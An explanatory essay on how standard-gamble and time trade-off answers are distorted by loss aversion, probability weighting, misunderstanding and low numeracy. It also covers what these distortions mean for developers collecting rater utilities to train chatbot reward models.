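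Lipman and Pachur found some support for the idea that attention matters. They hid each part of the question behind a box that respondents had to click open, and recorded how long each box stayed open. People who spent relatively more time on the probabilities gave higher values in the gambles, and those who spent more on the health states gave lower ones. The correlations were weak and don't show that attention changed the answers, but they suggest that the layout of a rating screen could affect the utilities a developer collects.

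### Correcting the answers

If the biases are regular enough, a researcher can correct for them and calculate the utility from the answer. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) give formulas for this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They prefer to correct biases by discussing them with the respondent, and offer the formulas for when that is impossible. In their experiment, the formulas removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents.

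Oliver tried five sets of corrections on his data, using values that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992, including λ = 2.25 for loss aversion. Correcting for loss aversion alone reduced the number of significant inconsistencies from three out of seven to one. It also lowered the median value of 10 years from 0.75 to 0.57. No version that included probability weighting did better than the raw answers, and most did worse. Oliver suggests that weights estimated from money gambles may not apply to years of life. His sample was only 30 people, and a test that small can easily miss an inconsistency that remains.

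Another difficulty is that respondents may use different reference points. A respondent who treats the sure outcome as the status quo sees both gains and losses in the lottery, one who starts from full health sees only losses, and one who starts from death sees only gains. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, a stated 0.90 becomes about 0.65 in the mixed case, 0.83 with only losses, and 0.71 with only gains.

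Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) compared these three corrections in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*. Forty-five healthy people valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis by standard gamble and time trade-off. The all-gains correction came closest to the time trade-off values. The mixed correction, which prospect theory favours, gave lower values than any other method. Van Osch and colleagues accepted the theory and concluded that time trade-off values are too high as well. Allowing for the unequal value of years barely changed the time trade-off results, so that bias was too small to offset the upward ones. Someone less confident in prospect theory could take the same results as a sign that the mixed correction goes too far.

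Measuring each person's biases is a stronger approach than using averages from money gambles. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema did this in 2019, and Lipman and Pachur report that the gap between gambles and time trade-offs shrinks or disappears once researchers measure and correct for attitudes to time and risk. This requires extra work from respondents. Van Osch and colleagues needed a separate session, 90 minutes on average, just to measure how each person valued length of life.

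*Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2010), a meta-analysis of 27 studies, provides the largest body of evidence. It uses rating scales, on which people score health states directly, as a benchmark. These scores depend heavily on which other states are on the list, but the distortions vary from study to study and should largely average out. Across 1,318 respondents, rating-scale values were lower than standard-gamble values by 0.23 standard deviations of the difference between the two. After corrections for weighting, loss aversion and framing, the gap was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.05. Time trade-offs agreed with rating scales without correction, which supports Bleichrodt's view that the biases in time trade-offs mostly cancel out.

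That result is impressive for averages, but it is little evidence about individuals, because Doctor and colleagues corrected the mean of each study, not each person's answer. They also needed the correlation between a respondent's ratings and the same respondent's gamble values for their calculations, and the two published estimates were only 0.16 and 0.22. A health service can use a good average, but a reward model trained on thousands of different prompts, perhaps with one gamble on each, also needs the individual answers to be informative.

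Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than successful prediction, since two methods can share an error. In *The Predictive Validity of Prospect Theory versus Expected Utility in Health Utility Measurement* (2009), Abellán-Perpiñán, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades found that utilities calculated with prospect theory predicted people's later choices and rankings among risky health prospects better than utilities calculated with expected utility. The advantage disappeared for decisions about health over time. A correction that works for gambles may therefore not help with a task that contains no gamble, such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

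### Which part of the answer is a bias?

All these corrections presuppose that loss aversion and probability weighting are mistakes. A single gamble can't settle that, because the loss-aversion equation rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = λ × u / (1 − u)

which has two unknowns, λ and u, and only one answer to work from. The experiment by Cooper and colleagues shows the ambiguity well. They asked about 300 people in the United Kingdom to gamble between life situations, from a much-loved job and close family down to illness and isolation. In the personal gambles, the typical respondent refused a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome but accepted a 1 in 5 chance, which puts the indifference probability near 0.68 and p / (1 − p) at about 2.2. Perhaps the drop to the worse situation really was 2.2 times as important as the rise to the better one. Or perhaps the two steps were equal and people counted losses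 2.2 times over, which is very close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. The answers are the same either way.

Bleichrodt wants to remove biases such as loss aversion and probability weighting from measured utilities. He argues that recommending a treatment is a question of what ought to be done, and that expected utility is still the leading theory of how people ought to choose under risk, while prospect theory only describes how they do choose. If the utilities contain these biases, an expected-utility calculation will recommend the wrong treatments because it assumes the biases are absent.

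Cooper and colleagues are wary of this move. They write that in public policy it would be "a bold claim" to say that a researcher's statistical model describes voters' preferences more accurately than the voters do. A person who refuses a risky operation may have considered the odds correctly and still dislike the risk. Lowering that person's utilities would then overrule a considered refusal. Oliver thinks health values should include people's attitudes to risk because medical decisions involve it, but he regards the extra weight people put on the bad outcome as a bias and wants a gamble that avoids it.

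The dispute has large practical consequences. Cooper and colleagues used their gambles to calculate what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, which has a mean of 7.45 out of 10. Depending on the method, this level was between 0.46 and 1.76 points below the mean. Using Gonzalez and Wu's median weights reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points, and using the weights of their most extreme participant reduced it to at most 0.36. Much of the public's apparent caution therefore depends on an uncertain correction. Some gambles used risks as small as one in a million, which the median weights inflate about 2,000 times, but Cooper and colleagues found no study that had measured weights for probabilities below 1%.

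If a person gives one value for 20 years of life in a direct gamble and another in a chained one, a researcher who wants to respect the person's answers can't defer to both. Loss aversion is also a particular concern with chatbots. Neither the rater nor the user ever had the adequate answer about paracetamol, so it becomes something to lose only because the question describes it as certain. A preference that comes from the layout of the question is a weak basis for shaping a model's behaviour.

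But a developer would want to learn about a strong dislike of dangerous answers, and the formulas can't separate it from bias. For the cautious rater who switched at 0.98, correcting for loss aversion with λ = 2 cuts the ratio between the two steps from 49 to 24.5. Correcting for weighting as well cuts it to 3.3. If the rater was right about liver damage, the developer has removed more than nine-tenths of the safety signal. The size of the cut also depends on which published weights the developer uses. The 3.3 comes from Gonzalez and Wu's median figures. Tversky and Kahneman's weights, which they estimated from 25 people's answers about sums of money, would leave a ratio of about 7. Using the same figures for everyone would create further errors if people differ systematically, for example if older adults are more drawn to certainty.

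### Strength of preference without risk

An older objection would apply even to a person who obeyed expected utility perfectly. Such a person might consider the improvement from a dangerous answer to an adequate one equal to the improvement from adequate to excellent, but still refuse to trade the adequate answer for a 50% chance of the excellent one and a 50% chance of the dangerous one, because they dislike risk. If they switch to the gamble only when the chance of the excellent answer reaches 70%, the adequate answer's utility is 0.70 and its strength of preference is 0.50. Both numbers can be correct because they measure different things, and the gamble gives only the utility.

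Decision theorists call a riskless measure of strength of preference a measurable value function. Bleichrodt and Johannesson use it as a theoretical basis for rating scales, and treat the standard gamble as the appropriate way to measure von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. They cite Dyer and Sarin on how value and utility are related. Under expected utility, the two differ by a person's attitude to risk, and no set of gambles can separate that attitude from how fast the value of improvements diminishes.

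Bleichrodt later argued that the distinction may matter less once researchers drop expected utility. In prospect theory, a person can avoid risks because of probability weighting and loss aversion, without a separate utility function for risky choices. One scale could then serve for both kinds of decision, and he cites experiments that support this. The meta-analysis by Doctor and colleagues fits this idea, since corrected gambles agreed on average with ratings that involve no risk. On this view, though, only the corrected answer measures strength of preference, so a developer who wants to measure it has to accept the corrections and their uncertainty.

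A developer who follows Whitfill and Slocum's argument wants utilities under risk, because nobody knows which prompts users will send. But raters may imagine a different risk from the one the developer faces. A 2% chance of a dangerous answer is a gamble for one user, but across a million such conversations it means about 20,000 dangerous answers. Cooper and colleagues asked respondents about both personal risks and policies that would leave some of the population better off and others worse off. In gambles between living states, the median ratio was about 2.2 for personal risks and 6.1 for policies, and 73% of respondents were more cautious about inequality in society than about risks to themselves. The same raters could therefore give quite different utilities for the same chatbot answers, depending on whether the question describes a chance for one user or a share of all users.

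## How many people understand the question?

Probability weighting and loss aversion distort the answers of people who understand the gamble. Other respondents misread the question or refuse to engage with it, and many of them still give a number. Researchers have reported such problems in between 4% and well over 40% of a sample, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they count as a failure.

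### What researchers count as a failure

Some signs of misunderstanding are easy to see, but people who understood the question can also show them. Respondents may skip a question, rank one outcome above another and then give the preferred one a lower value, or refuse every gamble however good the odds, which puts their indifference probability at or near 100%. If many answers are exactly 50%, people have probably picked the middle of the scale. However, a person who understood the question may reject all risk of death on principle, or sincerely place an outcome halfway between the anchors. Someone who misread the probability as a mark out of 100 may show none of these signs.

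Two surveys that used the time trade-off show how much the definition of understanding matters. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, 2,033 people valued five health states each, and the researchers flagged 888 of them (43.7%) as possibly not having understood or engaged with the task. They flagged anyone who gave all five states the same value, rated more than three of them worse than death, or contradicted the logical order of the states more than once. Another 293 people started the questions but gave up, 197 of them before finishing the first one. The main analysis included fewer than half of those who started.

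*Estimating a Preference-Based Index from the Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation–Outcome Measure* reports on face-to-face interviews with 225 people in England. About 41% of respondents called the time trade-off rather or very difficult, but the full group completed 99.7% of the valuations, and nobody met the researchers' criteria for exclusion. The interviewers doubted the respondent's understanding in only 4.9% of interviews. An interviewer can explain a question again, which should prevent some misunderstandings, but may be slow to notice that a polite respondent hasn't followed.

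Neither figure carries over directly to the standard gamble, which adds probabilities to the question. The gamble also has no single definition of failure, so a failure rate means little unless the criterion is reported with it. *Exclusion criteria as measurements II* (Dewitt, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2019) examined how eight common exclusion rules affected the utilities from an online standard-gamble survey of 1,164 Americans.

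The lowest failure rates come from checks that almost anyone should pass. Lipman and Pachur, who used both methods online, included a few choices with an obvious answer, such as between a certain ten years with diabetes and a certain eleven years in full health. They excluded seven of the 195 people who finished (about 4%) for failing these checks. The checks involved no risk, so they could detect people who clicked without reading but not people who misunderstood the odds.

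### A standard gamble with the British public

Cooper and colleagues surveyed 300 people using standard-gamble questions and drew conclusions about AI from the answers. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and political party so that the sample would resemble the UK population. The outcomes in the gambles were death and five life situations, labelled from A (the best) to E.

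Each person faced twelve gambles. Four were personal gambles, framed as medical decisions, and four were policy gambles, in which the sure option gave everyone the same life. The last four were further personal gambles that tested whether the answers were consistent with each other. Every gamble started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time the respondent refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. The gamble ended when the respondent accepted. Respondents could also press "can't choose", and if they were still undecided at the next odds, the researchers recorded the gamble as undecidable.

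After three people were excluded because their connections dropped, 297 remained. Of these, 17% left at least one gamble unfinished: 8% finished the policy gambles but not all the personal ones, 4% did the reverse, and 5% finished neither set. Their reasons included too little context, reluctance to decide for others, and discomfort with choices about death. When Cooper and colleagues left out the gambles that involved death, completion rose to 90%, so some people had left gaps because they disliked the question, not because they couldn't follow it. Gambles about chatbot responses would rarely mention death so directly, so 10% is probably a better estimate of how many raters would leave gaps.

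Another 5.1% rated the situations out of order, for example by giving a clearly better life a lower satisfaction score than a worse one. The rating task involves no lottery, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether people understood the gambles. The criterion is also debatable, because some pilot participants explained that they wanted challenges in life and not a "perfect" one. Cooper and colleagues discarded out-of-order ratings as misunderstandings of life satisfaction, and found similar results when they included them.

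### What the validation can detect

To check comprehension, the researchers first ran the survey with 20 people on supervised video calls, and report that this group understood it well. The supervised participants took longer than the unsupervised sample, averaging 29 minutes compared with 23, but the two groups did not differ significantly in caution, completion or how well a utility model predicted their choices.

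This is only mildly reassuring. With 20 people in one group, the comparison would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The supervised participants also failed more attention checks than the others, an average of 0.2 each against 0.07. If they did understand the gambles better, attention checks are a poor measure of understanding. One check asked people to confirm that they were completing an online survey, which doesn't test whether they understand odds. Cooper and colleagues don't report asking respondents to explain a gamble or say which of two lotteries was riskier, and they didn't repeat the survey to see whether people gave the same answers.

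The test of fit is more demanding. For each respondent, the researchers estimated the utilities of four situations and a number for how consistently that person chose the better option. They calculated McFadden's pseudo-r², which is 0 if the model predicts no better than a baseline without the utilities and 1 if it predicts perfectly. It exceeded 0.2, a common threshold for a good fit, for 53% of respondents. The other 47% fell short even though the model had five adjustable numbers to explain eight gambles. Some of them may have been confused, but loss-averse people who understood every question could also fit badly, because the model assumes expected utility.

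Careless answers are hard to spot in this design because each gamble ends at the first acceptance, so a person's choices within it can never contradict each other. The table shows how often someone who tossed a coin at every offer would first accept at each set of odds, and the indifference probability that Cooper and colleagues' scoring method would record.

| First odds of the worse outcome accepted | Recorded indifference probability | Share of a coin-tosser's answers |
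|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.68 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.86 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.97 | 6.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 or less | above 0.99 | 6.25% |

The real answers don't look very different from those of coin-tossers. When respondents chose between situation D for certain and a lottery over C and E, a quarter of the answers were 0.29 or below, the median was 0.68, and a quarter were 0.78 or above. About 68% of respondents were cautious on this gamble, compared with 50% of coin-tossers. A single answer from this survey is therefore weak evidence that the respondent was thinking about the odds.

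The evidence against random answering is much stronger across several gambles. People who were cautious about their own lives also tended to be cautious about policy, with a correlation of 0.62, whereas random answers would give a correlation of about zero. Random answering also wouldn't explain why people were more cautious about society than about themselves. Most respondents were clearly not answering at random, but they could still have been following a simple rule, such as refusing the first two offers whatever they were, which would produce a correlation without any weighing of outcomes.

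Cooper and colleagues conclude in their preprint that AI systems making decisions for others, especially for large populations, should be more precautionary. This conclusion rests on the policy gambles, which pilot participants found harder than the personal ones. Respondents who couldn't work out a policy gamble and chose the equal outcome by default would look strongly averse to inequality. Some people refused policies with even a one in a million risk of death, which could be a firm moral view or a refusal to consider the trade. Cooper and colleagues offer other explanations for the extra caution, such as habits learned in real life, where outcomes are less certain than in a survey. They also recommend human supervision, for now and perhaps always, for any AI system that needs such utilities.

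Their sensitivity test covers only one possible distortion, the overweighting of very small risks. Under the most extreme of Gonzalez and Wu's weights, where a one in a million risk counts as about 3 in 100, respondents looked less cautious but the overall pattern was similar. But the test applies the same weights to everyone and assumes that respondents noticed the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Someone who read both as "tiny" would have stopped at an arbitrary point on the list.

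The results also don't make clear who had trouble. Cooper and colleagues break down completion and caution by political allegiance, but not by age or numeracy. They recruited 114 people aged 55 or over, enough for at least a rough comparison by age.

### Where respondents look

A person who never looks at the probabilities can't be answering a standard gamble. Lipman and Pachur used their click-to-open boxes to measure how each person divided their attention between the probabilities, the health states and the durations, with 1 meaning an equal share. The average was 1.16 for health states, 1.07 for probabilities and 0.78 for durations. At least three-quarters of respondents gave the probabilities an equal share or more.

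That is a sensible way to read the question. Apart from the attention checks, every outcome except death lasted ten years, so respondents had no differences in duration to compare. Respondents also spent slightly longer on the lottery than on the sure outcome, which makes sense because the sure outcome changed less.

However, respondents who looked at a probability did not necessarily understand it. They typically kept a box open for less than a second, which is long enough to read "40%" but doesn't show how they interpreted it. They also worked faster and opened fewer boxes as the session went on. Lipman and Pachur suggest that this reflects learning, but it could also reflect fatigue, since each person made 46 choices for the gamble and another 46 for the time trade-off. The study therefore suggests that few people in a fairly young online sample (average age 36) ignored the odds altogether,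 but they may have misunderstood the question in other ways.

### Preference or confusion?

Even a regular pattern in people's answers may not reflect what they want. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk from lotteries. In the experiments, 673 people put a dollar value on sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 contained nothing. When the set was a lottery, the participant received the contents of one random box, and when it was a "mirror", the participant received the average of all the boxes, which for this set was a certain $22.50.

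Valuing that mirror at anything but $22.50 is a mistake, because there is no risk to like or dislike. Yet participants made the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries, to roughly the same degree. They overvalued sets with a few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, which looks like probability weighting although no probabilities were involved. They also showed apparent loss aversion when they couldn't lose. Participants who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payoff. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

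If that is right, a developer has little reason to preserve the loss aversion in raters' answers. But another explanation is that many participants didn't understand the experiment. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the 25% who made none, the typical participant correctly valued mirrors, which involve no risk, but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

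In the comprehension questions, participants considered 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 containing nothing, and gave the chance of receiving $16, $8, $4 or $0. The correct answers are 50%, 0%, 0% and 50% for the lottery, and 0%, 100%, 0% and 0% for the mirror. Uri Simonsohn points out on the blog Data Colada that no question tested whether people understood how to report their values. A standard gamble has the same problem, since a rater can understand a 90% chance without understanding what it means to be indifferent.

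Simonsohn also compares how often people valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. About 3% of participants did this in earlier experiments, compared with 21% in Oprea's. Even among people with no comprehension errors, the rate was 12.4%. These answers are a useful measure of failure because no attitude to risk can justify them.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, not to test them. Participants could guess as often as they liked but had to find the right answer before moving on. The error rate fell by more than half over the course of the mirror questions. By Oprea's count, only 10% of participants consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries, and only 3% made the reverse mistake. The 3% figure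 is more relevant to standard gambles, which contain lotteries but no mirrors.

The 75% figure reflects a harsh standard, because it counts anyone who got even one of the eight questions wrong. If errors were independent, people who answered each question correctly 84% of the time would produce that result. For comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, one of which asks for a probability equivalent, the same kind of answer as a standard gamble. Participants answered both comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt in 90.7% of cases, or about 95% per question if errors were again independent. These figures average over all 30 tasks, and the probability question may well have been harder than most.

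Oprea's other defence is less convincing. He shows that people with no comprehension errors still misvalued mirrors on average, even though the median participant valued them correctly. But a minority with very wrong answers can move an average, and 12.4% of this group had valued a worse prospect above a better one. Oprea adds that about three-quarters of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. But if people carelessly chose a value at random between $0 and $25, more than 80% of their answers to the main tasks involving gains would also err in that direction, because most of the scale lies above $2.50 and below $22.50.

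Oprea's best evidence is the correlation between how people value mirrors and how they value lotteries, which persists among people who made no comprehension errors. But carelessness could explain that too, since a careless person will misvalue both. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025), a pair of mailing-list posts, includes the abstract of a revised comment that makes this argument. Both sides accept that measurement error can look like probability weighting in some designs, and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to it. On balance, Banki and colleagues' argument that people who understand a lottery have real attitudes to risk is the stronger one. For the rest of the sample, whether the cause is complexity or confusion hardly matters to a developer, because the answer doesn't measure a preference in either case.

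In Oprea's task, participants stated a sum of money, and random sums mimic probability weighting. In a standard gamble, people state a probability, and random answers have the opposite effect. Probability weighting pushes high answers higher, while random numbers between 0 and 1 pull a high average down towards 0.50. The two errors can partly cancel, so a sample with many biased and confused people may still produce a plausible average.

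Correcting that average for weighting can then increase the error. Suppose four-fifths of raters put the adequate answer about paracetamol at 0.98 and the rest enter random numbers. The average is 0.88, and a correction using Gonzalez and Wu's median figures lowers it to 0.65. The same correction would give 0.81 for the raters who understood. A developer who collects many answers to each question can limit the damage by using the median, which would still be 0.98. Most preference datasets have only one rater per question, so they don't allow this.

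## Do less numerate respondents give invalid answers?

Confusion about the question would do less harm if it affected all raters equally. If it mostly affects people who find numbers hard, standard gambles may measure numerate raters' preferences fairly well but barely measure other raters' preferences. This worry comes largely from one small 2001 study, whose evidence about the standard gamble is weaker than its main results make it appear.

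### Ninety-six women and three questions

Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing Values for Health*, studied 96 women volunteers aged 50 to 79. All had finished high school, and 52% had a college or postgraduate degree. The women took a three-item numeracy test, which Dieckmann (2008) describes in the research review *Numeracy*. One question asks how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the other two ask people to convert a percentage to a proportion and a proportion to a percentage (1 in 1,000 is 0.1%). Even in this well-educated group, 26% of the women got at most one question right, 37% got two, and 37% got all three.

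The women valued their own current health by standard gamble, time trade-off and visual analogue scale. The researchers checked these values against the women's self-reported health, reasoning that a woman in better health should give it a higher value. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

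| Numeracy questions right | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Visual analogue scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.16 (P = 0.44) | −0.13 (P = 0.54) | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.22 (P = 0.19) | 0.50 (P = 0.002) | 0.60 |

P is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if health and value were unrelated. On the visual analogue scale, the correlation was 0.50 among women with two correct answers, so the scale worked at every level of numeracy.

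Half of the women also used the gamble to value three diseases they imagined having (breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis), and said how much they feared each one. Among the most numerate women, 76% gave the lowest value to the disease they feared most, compared with only 35% of the least numerate. Ranking the diseases at random would give about the same result as the least numerate women's answers, at 33%. Woloshin and colleagues concluded that the validity of standard utility questions depends on how well a person handles numbers.

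The least numerate group contained only about 25 women, so the true correlation for the gamble could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.25. The negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that the true correlation is negative. The two gamble correlations, −0.16 and 0.22, aren't clearly different either, because a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if numeracy made no difference. The gap for the time trade-off is much harder to explain by chance, so the better evidence of a numeracy effect comes from a question that doesn't involve probabilities.

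The gamble also did badly among the women who got every numeracy question right. Their gamble answers had a correlation of 0.22 with self-reported health, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.50 for their time trade-off answers. If self-reported health is a fair benchmark, the gamble performed poorly for everyone, and choosing numerate raters wouldn't fix that.

But the benchmark favours the visual analogue scale, because reporting how healthy you are and marking your health on a line are nearly the same task. The two answers should agree whether or not either one measures strength of preference. Differences in attitudes to risk also lower the standard gamble's correlation with the benchmark, even among women who understood the question. But these differences should lower the correlation for numerate women too, so they don't explain a gap between the groups unless attitudes to risk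 vary more among the less numerate.

The high correlation between the least numerate women's marks on the scale and their health shows that they were paying attention and could put a value on their own health. It also makes it less likely that most of them read the gamble's probability as a mark out of 100, because their gamble answers should then have followed their health about as closely as their marks on the scale did. The near-zero correlation between their gamble answers and their health looks more like the result of guesswork or a mixture of different mistakes.

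The comparison of diseases is a better test of the gamble because it checks each woman's answers against her other answers. A woman who overweights small risks or hates losses does so for all three diseases, so those habits shouldn't change the order in which she values them. The test's weakness is that a woman may fear breast cancer most because she thinks she is likely to get it, but consider heart disease worse to live with. This could well be more common among less numerate women, since several studies in Dieckmann's review found that they overestimate their risk of breast cancer by more than other women do.

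### Other tests of numeracy

A smaller study, *Numeracy and the shortcomings of utility assessment in head and neck cancer patients* (Schwartz, McDowell and Yueh, 2004), used interviewers' ratings of how well each patient was functioning as well as the patients' own ratings. It recruited 18 newly diagnosed patients, half of them numerate. The numerate patients' utilities correlated with the interviewers' ratings at between 0.41 and 0.57, compared with between −0.16 and 0.06 for the non-numerate patients. Numerate patients who called their quality of life good had an average utility of 0.95, and those who called it poor had 0.43. Among non-numerate patients the order was reversed, with averages of 0.45 for good and 0.77 for poor, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

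The pattern matches the one Woloshin and colleagues found, which is some reassurance that neither result is due to chance. But with nine patients in a group, even a correlation as strong as 0.57 would arise by chance about one time in nine. The study is also better evidence about utility questions in general than about the standard gamble in particular.

Larger samples are available for questions without a lottery. In *Validation of the subjective numeracy scale*, Zikmund-Fisher, Smith and colleagues (2007) tested whether people's ratings of their own numeracy predict how well they handle such questions. The scale has eight items about how good people think they are with numbers and how they like to receive numerical information. In surveys of 245 people at a veterans' hospital and 1,234 members of an internet panel, those with higher scores were significantly more likely to complete a time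 trade-off or a person trade-off effectively. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many patients with one condition a treatment would have to help to be as worthwhile as a treatment that helps a given number with another condition. Self-ratings predicted performance almost as well as an objective test did.

People can complete a question without answering it validly, so these surveys probably understate the problem. Less numerate people seem to have trouble making trade-offs as well as handling risks, a conclusion Dieckmann also draws from these studies. A developer who removed the lottery but kept the trade-off might therefore still see much of the numeracy gap.

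Oliveira, Agostinho and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health states*, gave the same three numeracy questions to 243 people in Portugal, who also valued health states using a simplified time trade-off. The researchers looked for logical errors, such as giving a lower value to a state that is better in one respect and no worse in any other. The error rate was 60% among people who answered at most one numeracy question correctly and 40% among the rest. Yet the number of people the researchers had to exclude did not differ significantly between the groups.

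The second finding is only weak reassurance, because the rules for discarding time trade-off answers allowed most logical errors and so could hardly detect a difference in how often people made them. The low-numeracy group also had only about 35 people. Respondents marked a number of years on a line, which Oliveira and colleagues compare to a visual analogue scale. A full standard gamble is more demanding, so the gap between numeracy groups could be wider there.

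Less numerate people can also be less consistent when they make ordinary choices. In *Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, kidney-transplant patients in Italy answered three numeracy questions and made a series of choices between options. Compared with patients who got no numeracy questions right, choices were 18% more consistent among those with one right answer, 39% with two and 63% with three. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if the least numerate patients picked the better of two options 73% of the time, the most numerate would pick it about 84% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices would treat the less numerate patients as if they had weaker preferences. Numeracy probably matters less when people compare chatbot answers, because most of those comparisons contain no numbers, whereas the transplant choices involved waiting times and infection risks.

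### Education and reading

Evidence is mixed on whether people with less schooling, who are likely to be less numerate, make more errors. In *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017) analysed face-to-face interviews with 1,296 people in five Chinese cities. About 44% gave at least one inconsistent valuation. Education, grouped into five levels from primary school to a master's degree or doctorate, did not significantly predict inconsistency. Earlier studies elsewhere found more inconsistency among less educated people, while a previous study in China found more among the well educated.

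The interviewer mattered more. People interviewed by one member of the team were about seven times as likely to give severely inconsistent answers as those interviewed by a colleague with typical results, though this estimate is very uncertain (1.9 to 28). Interviewers also improved with practice, and people who spent longer on the worked example made fewer slight errors. A patient interviewer may be able to close an education gap that would return online, where raters usually work alone.

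Reading skill could account for some of what looks like a numeracy problem. *Health literacy and logical inconsistencies in valuations of hypothetical health states* (Al Sayah, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,209 Canadians who had answered time trade-off questions. The 7% with inadequate health literacy were 2.2 times as likely as the others to give an inconsistent valuation (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0). People who reported trouble reading health information or understanding written information made more errors, but those who lacked confidence filling in medical forms did not. In *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision-Making*, a Swiss survey that asked 4,745 people to choose between types of health care, 26% failed a consistency test, and failure was associated with low education and lower health literacy.

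Some studies may find only a small gap between more and less numerate respondents because the people who struggle most never enter the data. *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level (EQ-5D-5L)* reports that interviewers in Kenya ended the interview when a person couldn't follow the practice question despite repeated help, and sometimes found a replacement. One supervisor recalled only about two such cases among people who couldn't read, so the effect there was probably small. An online survey that lets confused people quit has the same problem, without a supervisor who can estimate how many were lost.

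### Errors that look like preferences

If less numerate raters give different answers from numerate ones, they may have different preferences, or they may have the same preferences and make more mistakes. *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues; working paper 2013, journal publication 2016) shows how easily these two explanations can be confused.

They used lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, all at even odds. In the first list, the safer lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish kroner. The riskier one paid 5 kroner or a larger prize, which rose from 60 kroner in the first row to 220 in the last. A person who cares only about the average payoff picks the safer lottery in the first two rows and the riskier one in the other eight. Now take someone with the same attitude to risk who answers at random in a share e of the rows. Half of those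 random answers are wrong, so the expected number of safe choices is

2 × (1 − e/2) + 8 × (e/2) = 2 + 3e

If e is 0.4, this person makes 3.2 safe choices on average and looks averse to risk, because mistakes can add a safe choice in eight rows but remove one in only two. The second list had different prizes, and a moderately cautious person would switch in its lower half. Mistakes on that list remove more safe choices than they add, so careless people look more willing to take risks than they are.

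Andersson and colleagues gave these lists and an intelligence test of pattern puzzles to adults from the general Danish population. People with higher test scores looked less averse to risk on the first list (a correlation of −0.073 among 1,756 people) but more averse on the second (0.114 among 1,142). Both correlations are tiny, but the same ability can't make people both less and more averse to risk. When the researchers' statistical model let the error rate vary with test scores, the link between ability and risk aversion was no longer significant, while people with lower scores clearly made more errors. People with the longest education also chose less randomly.

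The same arithmetic applies to a standard gamble. Imagine a choice list in which the chance of the excellent answer rises from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and a researcher who works out the indifference probability from the number of times the rater chose the sure answer. If the rater answers a share e of the rows at random, the average result is

recorded p = (1 − e) × true p + e × 0.5

| True indifference probability | Recorded with no errors | Recorded with e = 0.4 |
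|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

In the first row, two groups of raters value an adequate answer about paracetamol identically. The careful group's answers imply that the step from dangerous to adequate is 5.7 times as large as the step from adequate to excellent, while the error-prone group's answers imply that it is only 2.4 times as large. A developer could easily, but wrongly, conclude that less numerate people mind dangerous answers less. In the last row, the error goes the other way, and the error-prone raters seem to demand better odds than they really do. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove this bias, whose size depends on how often people make mistakes.

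Interview methods that stop the first time a rater's answer changes create a different bias. Suppose a rater's true indifference probability is 0.55, and the rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If titration starts at 100% and goes down in ten-point steps, the rater has to accept the lottery five times before reaching 50%. There is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of refusing by mistake before then, which makes the recorded value too high. If titration starts at 10% and goes up, the rater has to refuse five times, and the same 41% chance of accepting by mistake makes the recorded value too low. If less numerate raters make more of these errors, they would look more cautious than others when titration goes down and less cautious when it goes up. If the gap between the groups changes direction with the starting point, errors explain at least part of it.

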